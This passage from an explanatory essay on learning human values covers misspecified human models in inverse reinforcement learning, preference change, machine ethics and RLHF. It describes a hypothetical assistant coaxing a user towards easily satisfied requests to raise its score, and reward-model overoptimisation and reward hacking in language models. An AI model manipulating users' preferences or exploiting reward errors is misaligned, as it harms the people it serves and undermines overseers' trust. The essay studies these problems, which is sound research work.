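The human model a designer chooses may still be wrong. Suppose a distant café is worth 2 to a commuter and a nearby one is worth 1. In the mornings she thinks only a few minutes ahead, so the distant café never occurs to her and she goes to the nearby one. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ compares two hypotheses, the true values and the same values swapped.

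Each visit multiplies the odds in favour of the false hypothesis by $e$. Starting from even odds, its probability is 0.993 after five mornings and 0.99995 after ten. A better prior only delays the error. With a prior probability of 0.01, the false hypothesis would still reach 0.996 after ten mornings. Even if she remembers the distant café on 20 mornings out of 50, the false hypothesis ends up with odds of about 22,000 to 1.

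The machine's hypotheses included the true reward function. The machine rejected it because its model of the human was wrong, and under that model a false reward function predicted her behaviour better. The posterior does not show this error because it measures uncertainty only within the assumed model. A machine this confident in its conclusion also has little reason to let her correct it.

A designer could check whether the favoured hypothesis predicts the data well. Under this hypothesis, she chooses the nearby café 73% of the time, so ten visits in a row have a probability of only 4%, which might make the designer suspicious. But if the machine also learns $\beta$, it can conclude that she hardly ever makes mistakes, which would make the streak likely and remove the reason for suspicion.

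*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of error in simulations. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because a larger one is too many steps away to notice. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more. Across random tasks and a driving simulation, using the wrong model impaired inference far more than the irrationality did. When the machine had the correct model of the person's bias, the bias sometimes made their preferences easier to infer.

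### How wrong the human model can be

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how much error inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) sets two standards for the learned reward function. The weaker standard requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward function, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

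A learner that assumes optimal behaviour can't tolerate any error under either standard. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the pattern of their other mistakes. This covers occasional lapses, but not the commuter, who makes the same mistake most mornings. Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann learner can tolerate only a wrong value of $\beta$. The stricter standard still matters in practice, because a robot that can't find the best policy needs to know which of the others is better.

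All the standard models can infer the wrong values if they use a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. Suppose a child can have a biscuit now, worth 1, or a cake at the next step, worth 1.5. Her discount factor is 0.5, so the cake is worth 0.75 to her now, 0.25 less than the biscuit. From how often she takes the biscuit, a machine correctly infers the gap of 0.25. But if it assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and is given the biscuit's value of 1, it calculates that the cake is worth $0.75/0.9 \approx 0.83$. If both are available immediately, it will give her the biscuit even though she would prefer the cake.

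Skalse and Abate found this result surprising, because researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. However, they required an exact match, and expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct answer. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the errors and were more pessimistic, concluding that a very mild error in the human model can cause a very large error in the reward.

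*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion overall, but it also proves a negative result. A human model can be almost exactly right everywhere and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions in the data, which are such a tiny part of what the person might do that the model still matches their behaviour almost exactly overall. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, because real people are unlikely to have biases tailored to a particular dataset.

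The good news requires behaviour to respond smoothly to rewards. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never switch them to vanilla. If $\theta^*$ is the list of numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ is the machine's estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \leq \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{average error of the human model})$$

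The model's error is the divergence between its predictions and the person's actual choice probabilities, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant $c$ measures how sharply behaviour responds to changes in the reward. If $c$ is 1 and the model's error is 0.02, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 0.04, and halving the model's error halves this limit. Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in grids and a spacecraft-landing game, and a bias derived from real people's demonstrations. In these tests, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

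This result supports the effort to build better human models, but it assumes away the ambiguities described earlier. Potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour, so if the reward function can vary in that way, $c$ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. If behaviour depends only weakly on some value, $c$ is small. With $c$ at 0.01, the limit in the example rises from 0.04 to 4, which is too loose to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1. A model that predicts everyday choices accurately could therefore still be badly wrong about values those choices barely reflect. A small error in the reward can also cause a large loss if the machine acts in an environment where that error matters.

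### People who are still finding out what they like

Standard IRL also assumes that people already know what they want. Someone with a new film subscription might try westerns, comedies and thrillers before discovering that they like thrillers best. Their early choices reveal more about their curiosity than about their taste. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a machine that sees such a person's choices but not the reward the person experiences from each one.

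They consider two assumptions about how the person learns. A *no-regret* learner may explore in any way, as long as their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. A *Boltzmann learner* chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using their current reward estimates, which approach the true values over time.

If the person is a no-regret learner, the machine can find the best option simply by assuming that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the machine's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. In tasks with many states, the machine does this separately for each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

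But the machine can't learn how much the person likes anything else. Suppose they watch only thrillers from the first day. They may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or they may like all genres equally. Watching only thrillers gives them no regret in either case, so no method can guarantee that its estimates of the rewards will improve. This is a serious limit if thrillers become unavailable and the machine has to suggest another genre.

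A Boltzmann learner reveals more, because they keep choosing less attractive options from time to time. The machine counts how often they choose each option and applies the Boltzmann formula in reverse. If 60 of the last 100 films were thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns, and $\beta$ is 1, it estimates that thrillers are worth $\log(60/30) \approx 0.69$ more than comedies and $\log(60/10) \approx 1.79$ more than westerns. The person's early experiments distort these estimates, but matter less as later choices accumulate. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the machine's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error falls to roughly a tenth when the number of choices grows 100-fold.

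This guarantee holds only after the person has tried every option, and it becomes weak if they choose some option very rarely. The machine must also know $\beta$ and the sum of all the rewards, since adding the same constant to every reward wouldn't change the person's behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether a machine can efficiently match a Boltzmann learner's choice probabilities, and they acknowledge that people may never form the perfect estimates the model requires.

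Both kinds of learner also have a fixed reward function that they gradually discover. That may be accurate for someone who has always had a taste for thrillers without knowing it. But people also acquire tastes by trying things, and a recommendation system affects what they try. If someone comes to like thrillers because the system kept suggesting them, there was no earlier preference to discover.

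## The argument for learning values from the bottom up

A person's behaviour is often consistent with many different values, and a recommendation system can create the tastes it then learns. A designer might therefore prefer to state some values explicitly. Researchers in *machine ethics*, who study how to build moral decision-making into machines, have debated this choice for two decades. *Artificial Morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach, introduced the debate's usual terms, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) calls their scheme the most influential in the field.

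A *top-down* approach gives the machine a stated theory, principle or objective to apply. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, lists the golden rule, utilitarianism and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as candidates. A *bottom-up* approach has the machine learn from data or experience, and its goal, if it has one, works "more as an ideal to be discovered". Wallach's examples include simulated evolution and a moral education modelled on a child's. Bottom-up value learning is a narrower approach that infers values from behaviour, judgments and other data.

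Written constitutions for language models are the current example of the top-down approach. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and contrasts giving a model clear rules with cultivating its judgment. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company has moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles but kept some absolute bans, such as on helping with bioweapons. Anthropic uses the constitution in training to generate data and to rank the model's answers.

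Many systems mix the two approaches. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes one kind of hybrid, in which a machine learns how good each outcome is and then applies an ethical theory to choose between them. Dewey's agent fits this description, because it learns about utilities but its designer has already decided that it should maximise their average. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) presents another hybrid, for matching kidney donors with patients. Its designers asked members of the public which features of a patient were morally relevant, used the answers as a minimal theory, and derived the rest from data.

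The case for the bottom-up approach rests on four premises:

1. No one can write down a complete and correct objective in advance.
2. What people do, say and write carries enough information about what they value.
3. People have preferences that are stable and coherent enough to infer.
4. What people value, once someone has described it, is a fit target for a machine.

If all four are true, writing the objective down is hopeless, while inferring it is both possible and worthwhile.

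### Can anyone write the objective down?

Russell has long argued that nobody can state all the right goals and exceptions for a machine, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he thinks it impossible even to know what they all are. This is plausible even for a robot vacuum. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts could affect whether it should run, such as whether the baby is asleep or a guest has asthma. These facts combine in $2^{20}$ ways, just over a million, which is too many for the parents to decide one by one.

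Russell went further in October 2026, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, when he commented on OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, Russell said people imagine that the only solution is a machine that matches human aims perfectly and knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He regretted having used the term "alignment" in 2014 and rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run.

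These remarks support the first premise, but they also count against an ambitious version of the bottom-up approach. If perfect alignment is unattainable, neither a machine that learns values nor a designer who writes them down can achieve it. Russell defends a machine that stays uncertain and keeps learning. He also called for compulsory government certification of models before release, as with passenger aircraft. Certification needs written standards, so his programme has a top-down part.

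Defenders of written principles can reply that the principles don't have to state a complete objective. The parents could tell a robot built on a modern language model to keep the flat clean and use its judgment, and it could work out that it shouldn't run during the nap. The Midas story is different because his wish was granted literally, without any such judgment.

To apply written principles, a language model needs judgment, and it gets much of that from text that people wrote. A short constitution works only because the model has already learned, from the bottom up, what people mean by "clean" or "honest". Principles also conflict. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) points out that telling a system to be helpful and harmless doesn't resolve conflicts between the two. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) similarly argues that philosophers' theories often recommend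 incompatible actions, or none, and that some would require a machine to trace the endless consequences of an act.

None of this proves that learning does better. A robot that learns from the parents sees them decide in perhaps a few hundred of the same million combinations, so it too has to guess how one case resembles another. Written rules also have advantages when a few cases matter enormously. Hardly anyone has to decide whether to help with a bioweapon, so a ban is easier to state than to infer from behaviour. Engineers can also check explicit symbolic rules with established methods, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* notes, whereas checks on a learned system give only probabilities that rest on strong assumptions. This second advantage mostly disappears when the rule is a sentence used to train a neural network, because the network may not have learned to follow it. The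 difficulty of writing a complete objective is therefore a good reason to learn most of what people want, but it doesn't rule out writing some of it down.

### Do actions and words carry enough information?

Behaviour alone does not reveal what someone values, since even perfect knowledge of what they would do fits both a reward function and its exact opposite. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that a preference only ranks options and leaves out the person's reasons. A woman who turns down a cheap jacket may think it ugly, or she may object to how the factory treats its workers. A machine given only her choice can't predict whether she would buy a handsome jacket from the same factory.

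Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors propose modelling a decision in three stages. The woman first evaluates the jacket by separate standards, such as its looks, its price and the treatment of the workers, then weighs these against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. The standards can be complicated. Judging whether an act was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it.

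People can explain in words much of what their choices don't reveal. The woman can say why she won't buy from that factory, and other people have written at length about exploitation and beauty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models learn roughly what such concepts mean from text, and that researchers could build this knowledge into a structured model of how people decide. They thought the language models of 2024 were too limited to serve as models of people by themselves. Language models have improved a great deal since, but even a much better one would need evidence about this woman to learn how much extra she would pay to avoid exploitation, because the writing of millions of people reveals far less about that than about what "exploitation" means.

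The hypothesis of *resource rationality*, that many apparent mistakes come from a sensible use of limited time and attention, may help with the ambiguity of behaviour. Someone who takes the same road to work every day saves the effort of planning, even if a quicker road has opened. A machine could favour explanations of this kind in its prior, and treat decisions that people thought about for longer as better evidence of what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that this may succeed where a preference for simple explanations fails.

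This evidence counts against the idea that people are anti-rational and put effort into finding the worst option. It also counts against the idea that they act from habit and care about nothing, since someone who cared about nothing wouldn't spend an evening comparing prams. But it doesn't exclude a reward function that gives a point for exactly what the person did, because under that function they made no mistakes. To exclude it, a machine must also assume that people's aims are fairly simple. Actions and words may well carry enough information, but only for a machine that starts with substantial assumptions about people.

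### Are there settled preferences to find?

Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors mainly criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach to alignment, in which a utility function represents what a person wants and a good machine maximises it. One of their objections is that people can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

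Someone who is indifferent between two cups of coffee will take whichever comes with a free biscuit, but someone torn between two countries will probably stay torn if the second offers a slightly higher salary. Suppose people torn in this way split evenly both before and after the second country's salary rises. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ infers from the first split that the two countries are worth the same. If it values the rise at 1, it then predicts that 73% will choose the second country. When the split stays even, the machine can explain this by wrongly concluding that these people choose carelessly or hardly care about money.

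A machine could represent the dilemma correctly by keeping separate scores for freedom and security. It would still have to choose between them when it acts, or hand the decision back to the person.

Preferences also change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and abstract values. It collects evidence that all four shift. People often rate an option more highly after choosing it. They also view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Asking people what they want can therefore affect what they want.

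AI systems are among the causes of such changes. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed. The effect on each person was tiny, and expressing different emotions is not the same as changing one's values. Better evidence comes from a randomised study before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

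A partial remedy is to aim for *informed preferences*, meaning what someone would want if they knew more or thought for longer. This works for a diner who no longer wants to eat at a restaurant after learning that its kitchen is dirty. It doesn't work for someone who adapts to a bad marriage until they no longer wish to leave, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones.

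A Bayesian machine could treat a person's preferences as something that changes over time and keep updating its estimate. This would deal with the inference, but not with the question of which preferences to serve. It could even give the machine a reason to interfere. Suppose an assistant earns a score every evening for how well it satisfies the user's request. When the user wants to practise the violin, it can help only well enough to score 6. When they want short videos, it scores 9. If the user asks for the violin on 60 evenings out of 100 and for videos on 40, the total is

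$$60 \times 6 + 40 \times 9 = 720$$

If the assistant coaxes the user into 10 evenings of violin and 90 of videos, the total is 870. The assistant has understood every request and met it as well as it could, but it has also made the user easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this incentive arises when a system adds up rewards across situations and can influence which situation comes next. It is harder to detect than asking the parent whose answer is easier to satisfy, because the assistant's beliefs about the user stay true throughout. Kanwal and Tran observe that defining alignment as only satisfying people's expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that changes what they want.

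One possible fix is to make the assistant's own preferences incomplete. It would rank ways of handling the same sequence of requests, but have no preference between a sequence with 60 violin evenings and one with 10. It would then try to do each task well without any steady tendency to steer the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took this idea from work on machines that accept being shut down, and said in 2024 that it was unclear how to build such preferences at scale.

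Kanwal and Tran would limit a machine's influence directly. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the person's preferences at time $t$. They compare the preferences expected under the machine's policy $\pi$ with those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and require that

$$\sum_t d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right) \leq B$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences and $B$ is a fixed budget. They also cap the gap at each step. Suppose the user would want the violin on 60% of evenings without the assistant and wants it on 50% with it. The gap is 0.1 per evening, or 10 over 100 evenings, so a budget of 5 forbids it. But the same budget also forbids an inspiring teacher who raises the figure to 70%.

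Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as the comparison in education. They also accept that a baseline of leaving people alone fails those who are already addicted. They describe earlier work that tried a rule to avoid such judgments, which lets a machine act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and they expect the rule would often recommend it in practice.

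These objections are weaker against some uses of value learning than others. Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. The parents' wish for a healthy child will last longer than any robot vacuum they use. The third premise is much more doubtful for an assistant that someone uses for years, because the assistant will have caused some of the preferences it infers.

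### Should a machine serve what people value?

Allen and colleagues expected some philosophers to object that putting psychology into machine ethics confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. This objection would apply even if a machine had an accurate description of someone's values. Allen and colleagues thought it was too early to leave psychology out, but also worried that behaving just like a person might be too low a standard for a machine.

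Spizzirri bases a broader objection on Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment or a whim, following the crowd, misunderstanding the options or trying to influence the AI. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri argues that no amount of further behavioural data can establish what people ought to choose.

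This treats two problems as one. Whether someone misunderstood the options is a question of fact, which a machine can often answer by explaining the options and asking again. Hume's problem remains even when the machine knows every motive, because a man's wish for revenge may be clear and well informed and still be no reason to help him.

Researchers who work on assistance games can answer that they don't derive values from facts. They assume that a machine should promote a person's utility function, and use data only to estimate it. Spizzirri calls this assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice", so the gap between facts and values remains. Spizzirri also thinks the assumption is false. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and if he was right, no utility function can represent them completely.

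The charge of a hidden commitment is fair, but it applies to every approach. Any argument about what a machine should do needs at least one premise about what is right, and a constitution contains many. Hume's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the top-down approach, but it does mean that designers must state and defend their premise. Berlin's view is a more serious difficulty, but it also applies to every approach, since any machine that acts has to trade off conflicting values.

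De Font-Reaulx illustrates the choice of premise with a smoker who has a false belief. Suppose a man gets pleasure worth 10 from smoking, and a serious illness would be worth $-1{,}000$ to him. He believes that smoking adds half a percentage point to his risk of the illness, so he values it at $10 - 5 = 5$. In fact it adds 15 points, which makes its value $10 - 150 = -140$. A machine with all this information should fetch his cigarettes if its target is what he wants now, but not if its target is what he would want if he knew the facts.

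The machine could tell him the truth, but suppose there is only a 30% chance that he will believe it and stop. Telling him is then worth $0.7 \times (-140) = -98$. Hiding the cigarettes, if it works, is worth 0 minus the value he places on making his own decisions. If that value is below 98, a machine that maximises his informed utility will hide them. The machine could try to infer this value too, but he might put it at 200 today and at 20 in five years, as a grateful ex-smoker, and no fact about him determines which figure should count.

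Kanwal and Tran point out that public health already treats wants that come from misinformation or addiction as legitimate targets for intervention. Their own, more limited rule is that a machine must not worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences, and may help correct them where the evidence is reliable. Under this rule the machine may inform the smoker, but whether it may do more is left open. Another of their rules asks whether the person endorses the outcome at the end, which favours the ex-smoker's view. Without the limit on influence, that rule would also reward a machine for simply making people grateful.

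Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target for alignment. They think a machine should meet the standards that suit its role, which for a general-purpose assistant are those of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, respects their right to decide when the options are hard to compare, and lets their values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm others. Such an assistant would presumably tell the smoker the truth and not move the cigarettes.

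This is the most convincing answer to the smoker's case, but it means giving up the fourth premise as stated, because a person's own values would no longer be the machine's only target. The machine could still learn what good assistance is from people's judgments about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards for good assistance, which brings back the difficulty of combining many people's values.

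### What designers still decide

Even a machine that learns its values from people depends on decisions that its designers make in advance:

| Decision | Example | Can more data correct a bad choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | How likely it is that parents mind noise | Usually, if the prior gives the truth some probability and the data can tell the hypotheses apart |
| The human model | Whether a daily smoker likes smoking or lacks willpower | Sometimes, but a wrong model may still predict behaviour perfectly |
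| Whose data to use | Only people who own a robot vacuum | Not if the extra data come from the same people |
| Which preferences count | The smoker's present wishes or his informed ones | No |
| How much influence to allow | The baseline and the budget $B$ | No |

The prior is often the least worrying of these. If one designer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the parents mind the noise during a nap, and another starts with 0.1, five presses of the off switch raise those probabilities to 0.997 and 0.98. This uses the earlier probabilities of a press, 0.88 for a parent who minds and 0.27 for one who doesn't. The choice of data can be more worrying, because evidence from the robot's owners will never reveal that the noise wakes a downstairs neighbour who works nights and never touches the robot. Allen and colleagues urged designers to consider whose values they implement, and this matters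 as much in choosing data as in choosing principles.

Spizzirri sees the danger in making such choices permanent. A capable AI changes the world for which people chose its values, so even a good specification goes out of date if nobody can revise it. In one of Spizzirri's examples, consent may at first mean simply that the user approved an action. Once people trust an assistant as they would a friend, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and their approval no longer protects them.

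Spizzirri includes assistance games among the methods that fall into this trap. A Bayesian learner is only partly closed, because its probabilities keep changing while its list of hypotheses and its model of humans stay fixed. But if every hypothesis equates approval with consent, the machine cannot learn the difference from any evidence. Designers can add hypotheses later, though someone must then decide who may do so and on what grounds. Letting the machine revise everything automatically would be risky too, because a specification that follows people's views will also reflect any influence the machine has had on those views.

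These decisions rule out a purely bottom-up method, but they mostly limit the argument for learning values rather than defeat it. Nobody can list everything that parents want from a household robot, so it makes sense for the robot to learn much of it from what they do and say. Designers should instead write the rules that limit influence on people, protect those who supply no data, and govern the off switch, because mistakes about these may never show up in the data or may stop people from correcting other mistakes. Written rules are also easier to challenge, because anyone can read a sentence in a constitution and object to it. Few people will notice the value judgments in a choice of $\beta$ or of a baseline policy unless the designers explain them.

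## RLHF as value inference, and how its rewards get hacked

RLHF is the most widely used form of bottom-up value learning. Developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. Like Bayesian IRL, RLHF infers a reward function from human choices, but it keeps only one estimate of that function and trains the assistant intensively to score well on it.

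### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The starting model $\pi_0$ was trained on a huge amount of text, and usually also on example answers that people wrote. For a prompt $x$, such as a question about how long to boil an egg, it gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. Developers have the model generate two answers and ask a person, called a rater, which is better.

To infer a reward from such choices, they need a likelihood. Most use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

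$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta$ set to 1, so when one answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the rater prefers it 73% of the time.

The reward model is a neural network $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training chooses $\phi$ to make the raters' choices as probable as possible:

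$$\max_\phi \sum \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-))}}$$

The sum covers all the comparisons, with $y^+$ for the answer the rater preferred and $y^-$ for the other. If three out of four raters prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap in reward is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, because that gap predicts that the answer will be preferred 75% of the time. Raters usually see each pair only once, though, and the network pools the evidence from similar answers.

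Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The new model $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second term penalizes the new model for differing from the starting model. The *KL divergence* $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the new model often gives answers that the starting model hardly ever gave. $\tau$ sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given amount of change.

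### One best guess

When RLHF and Bayesian IRL use the same model of human behavior, they share its ambiguities. For example, raters never compare answers to different prompts, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt about eggs would fit the data equally well.

A standard reward model keeps only the best-fitting gap between the rewards of two answers, while a Bayesian also keeps the uncertainty about that gap. Suppose 3 out of 4 raters prefer one answer about eggs, and 300 out of 400 prefer one answer about rice. The standard model outputs a gap of 1.10 in both cases. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible share of raters as equally likely would still see a 19% chance that most people prefer the other egg answer, but practically no chance that most prefer the other rice answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty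 in RLHF* that reward models trained in the usual way with the Bradley-Terry likelihood provide no measure of uncertainty.

This loss matters because, in basic RLHF, developers freeze the reward model and then train the language model on its scores many times over, whereas AssistanceZero kept revising its estimate of the goal while it built. The RLHF objective does not account for how reliable a score is, so the language model gets the same reward for an answer with a well-supported score of 3 as for one whose 3 has little evidence behind it.

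### Bayesian inference about answers

There is nevertheless a sense in which the final step of RLHF is Bayesian. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the fact that the best possible model under the penalised objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same shape as Bayes' theorem. The starting model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the likelihood, and the trained model is the posterior. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, rearranges the objective into

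$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \tau \log Z - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, so maximising the objective means bringing $\pi$ as close as possible to $\pi^*$. This is variational inference, which AVRIL and QVIRL also use.

Suppose the starting model can answer the egg question in three ways. The table shows how often the best possible model would give each answer at two settings of $\tau$:

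| Answer | Score from the reward model | Starting model | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A few minutes" | 0 | 70% | 41% | 10% |
| Clear instructions | 1 | 29% | 47% | 31% |
| Ten pages about eggs | 3 | 1% | 12% | 59% |

Without the penalty, the model would write the ten pages every time. Korbak and his co-authors call this *distribution collapse*. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. A model that always wrote the same story would be a poor result, even if that story were the best possible. The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty preserves variety. It also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, to stop a model swearing, developers could define a target that excludes every answer with a swear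 word and keeps the others in their original proportions. They could then reach it by retraining the model or by discarding the excluded answers.

But the hypotheses in this inference are answers, whereas in Bayesian IRL they are reward functions. The 12% in the table is how often the model will write ten pages about eggs, not the probability that people want them. Korbak and his colleagues say they took the reward model as given, so their inference starts with no uncertainty about what people value.

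Halving $\tau$ squares the likelihood, which has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice. The share of ten-page answers rises from 12% to 59% without any new ratings. In ordinary Bayesian inference, confidence should grow only with evidence, but here it grows when a developer lowers the penalty.

### Errors in the reward model

Suppose raters would hate the ten pages. The reward model gave them a 3 because its training data contained only short answers, and among those the longer ones were usually better. The true worth of the ten pages is $-1$, while the other two scores are correct. The averages are then as follows:

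| | Starting model | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model | 0.32 | 0.82 | 2.07 | 3.00 |
| True worth | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.28 | −1.00 |

A little optimisation helps because it makes clear instructions more common, but further optimisation exploits the mistake in the reward. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

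Developers had often seen this happen, but measuring it with human raters would have been very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy while also recording the gold score.

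They optimised using both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't retrain the model, but it still shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

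$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ measures the early gains and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both depend on the method and the reward model. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1, when it picks from about 150 answers. Picking from 22,000 lowers the score to 0.75. Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which supports it much more strongly than fitting a curve afterwards would have.

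Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did barely better than chance. Making the language model larger hardly changed where the gold score peaked. At a given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it was no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

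The proxy's errors can make an answer worse than its score suggests, and they can also make quality fall as scores rise. If each score is the true worth plus random noise, the highest-scoring answers will tend to be ones whose scores the noise has raised. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. When worth and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 above average is on average only 2 better. A higher-scoring answer is still better on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality falls. Gao and his co-authors attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

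Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once as optimization against the proxy increases. A developer could therefore search for the turning point and stop there. Their algorithm for finding this point needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, but developers have few true scores.

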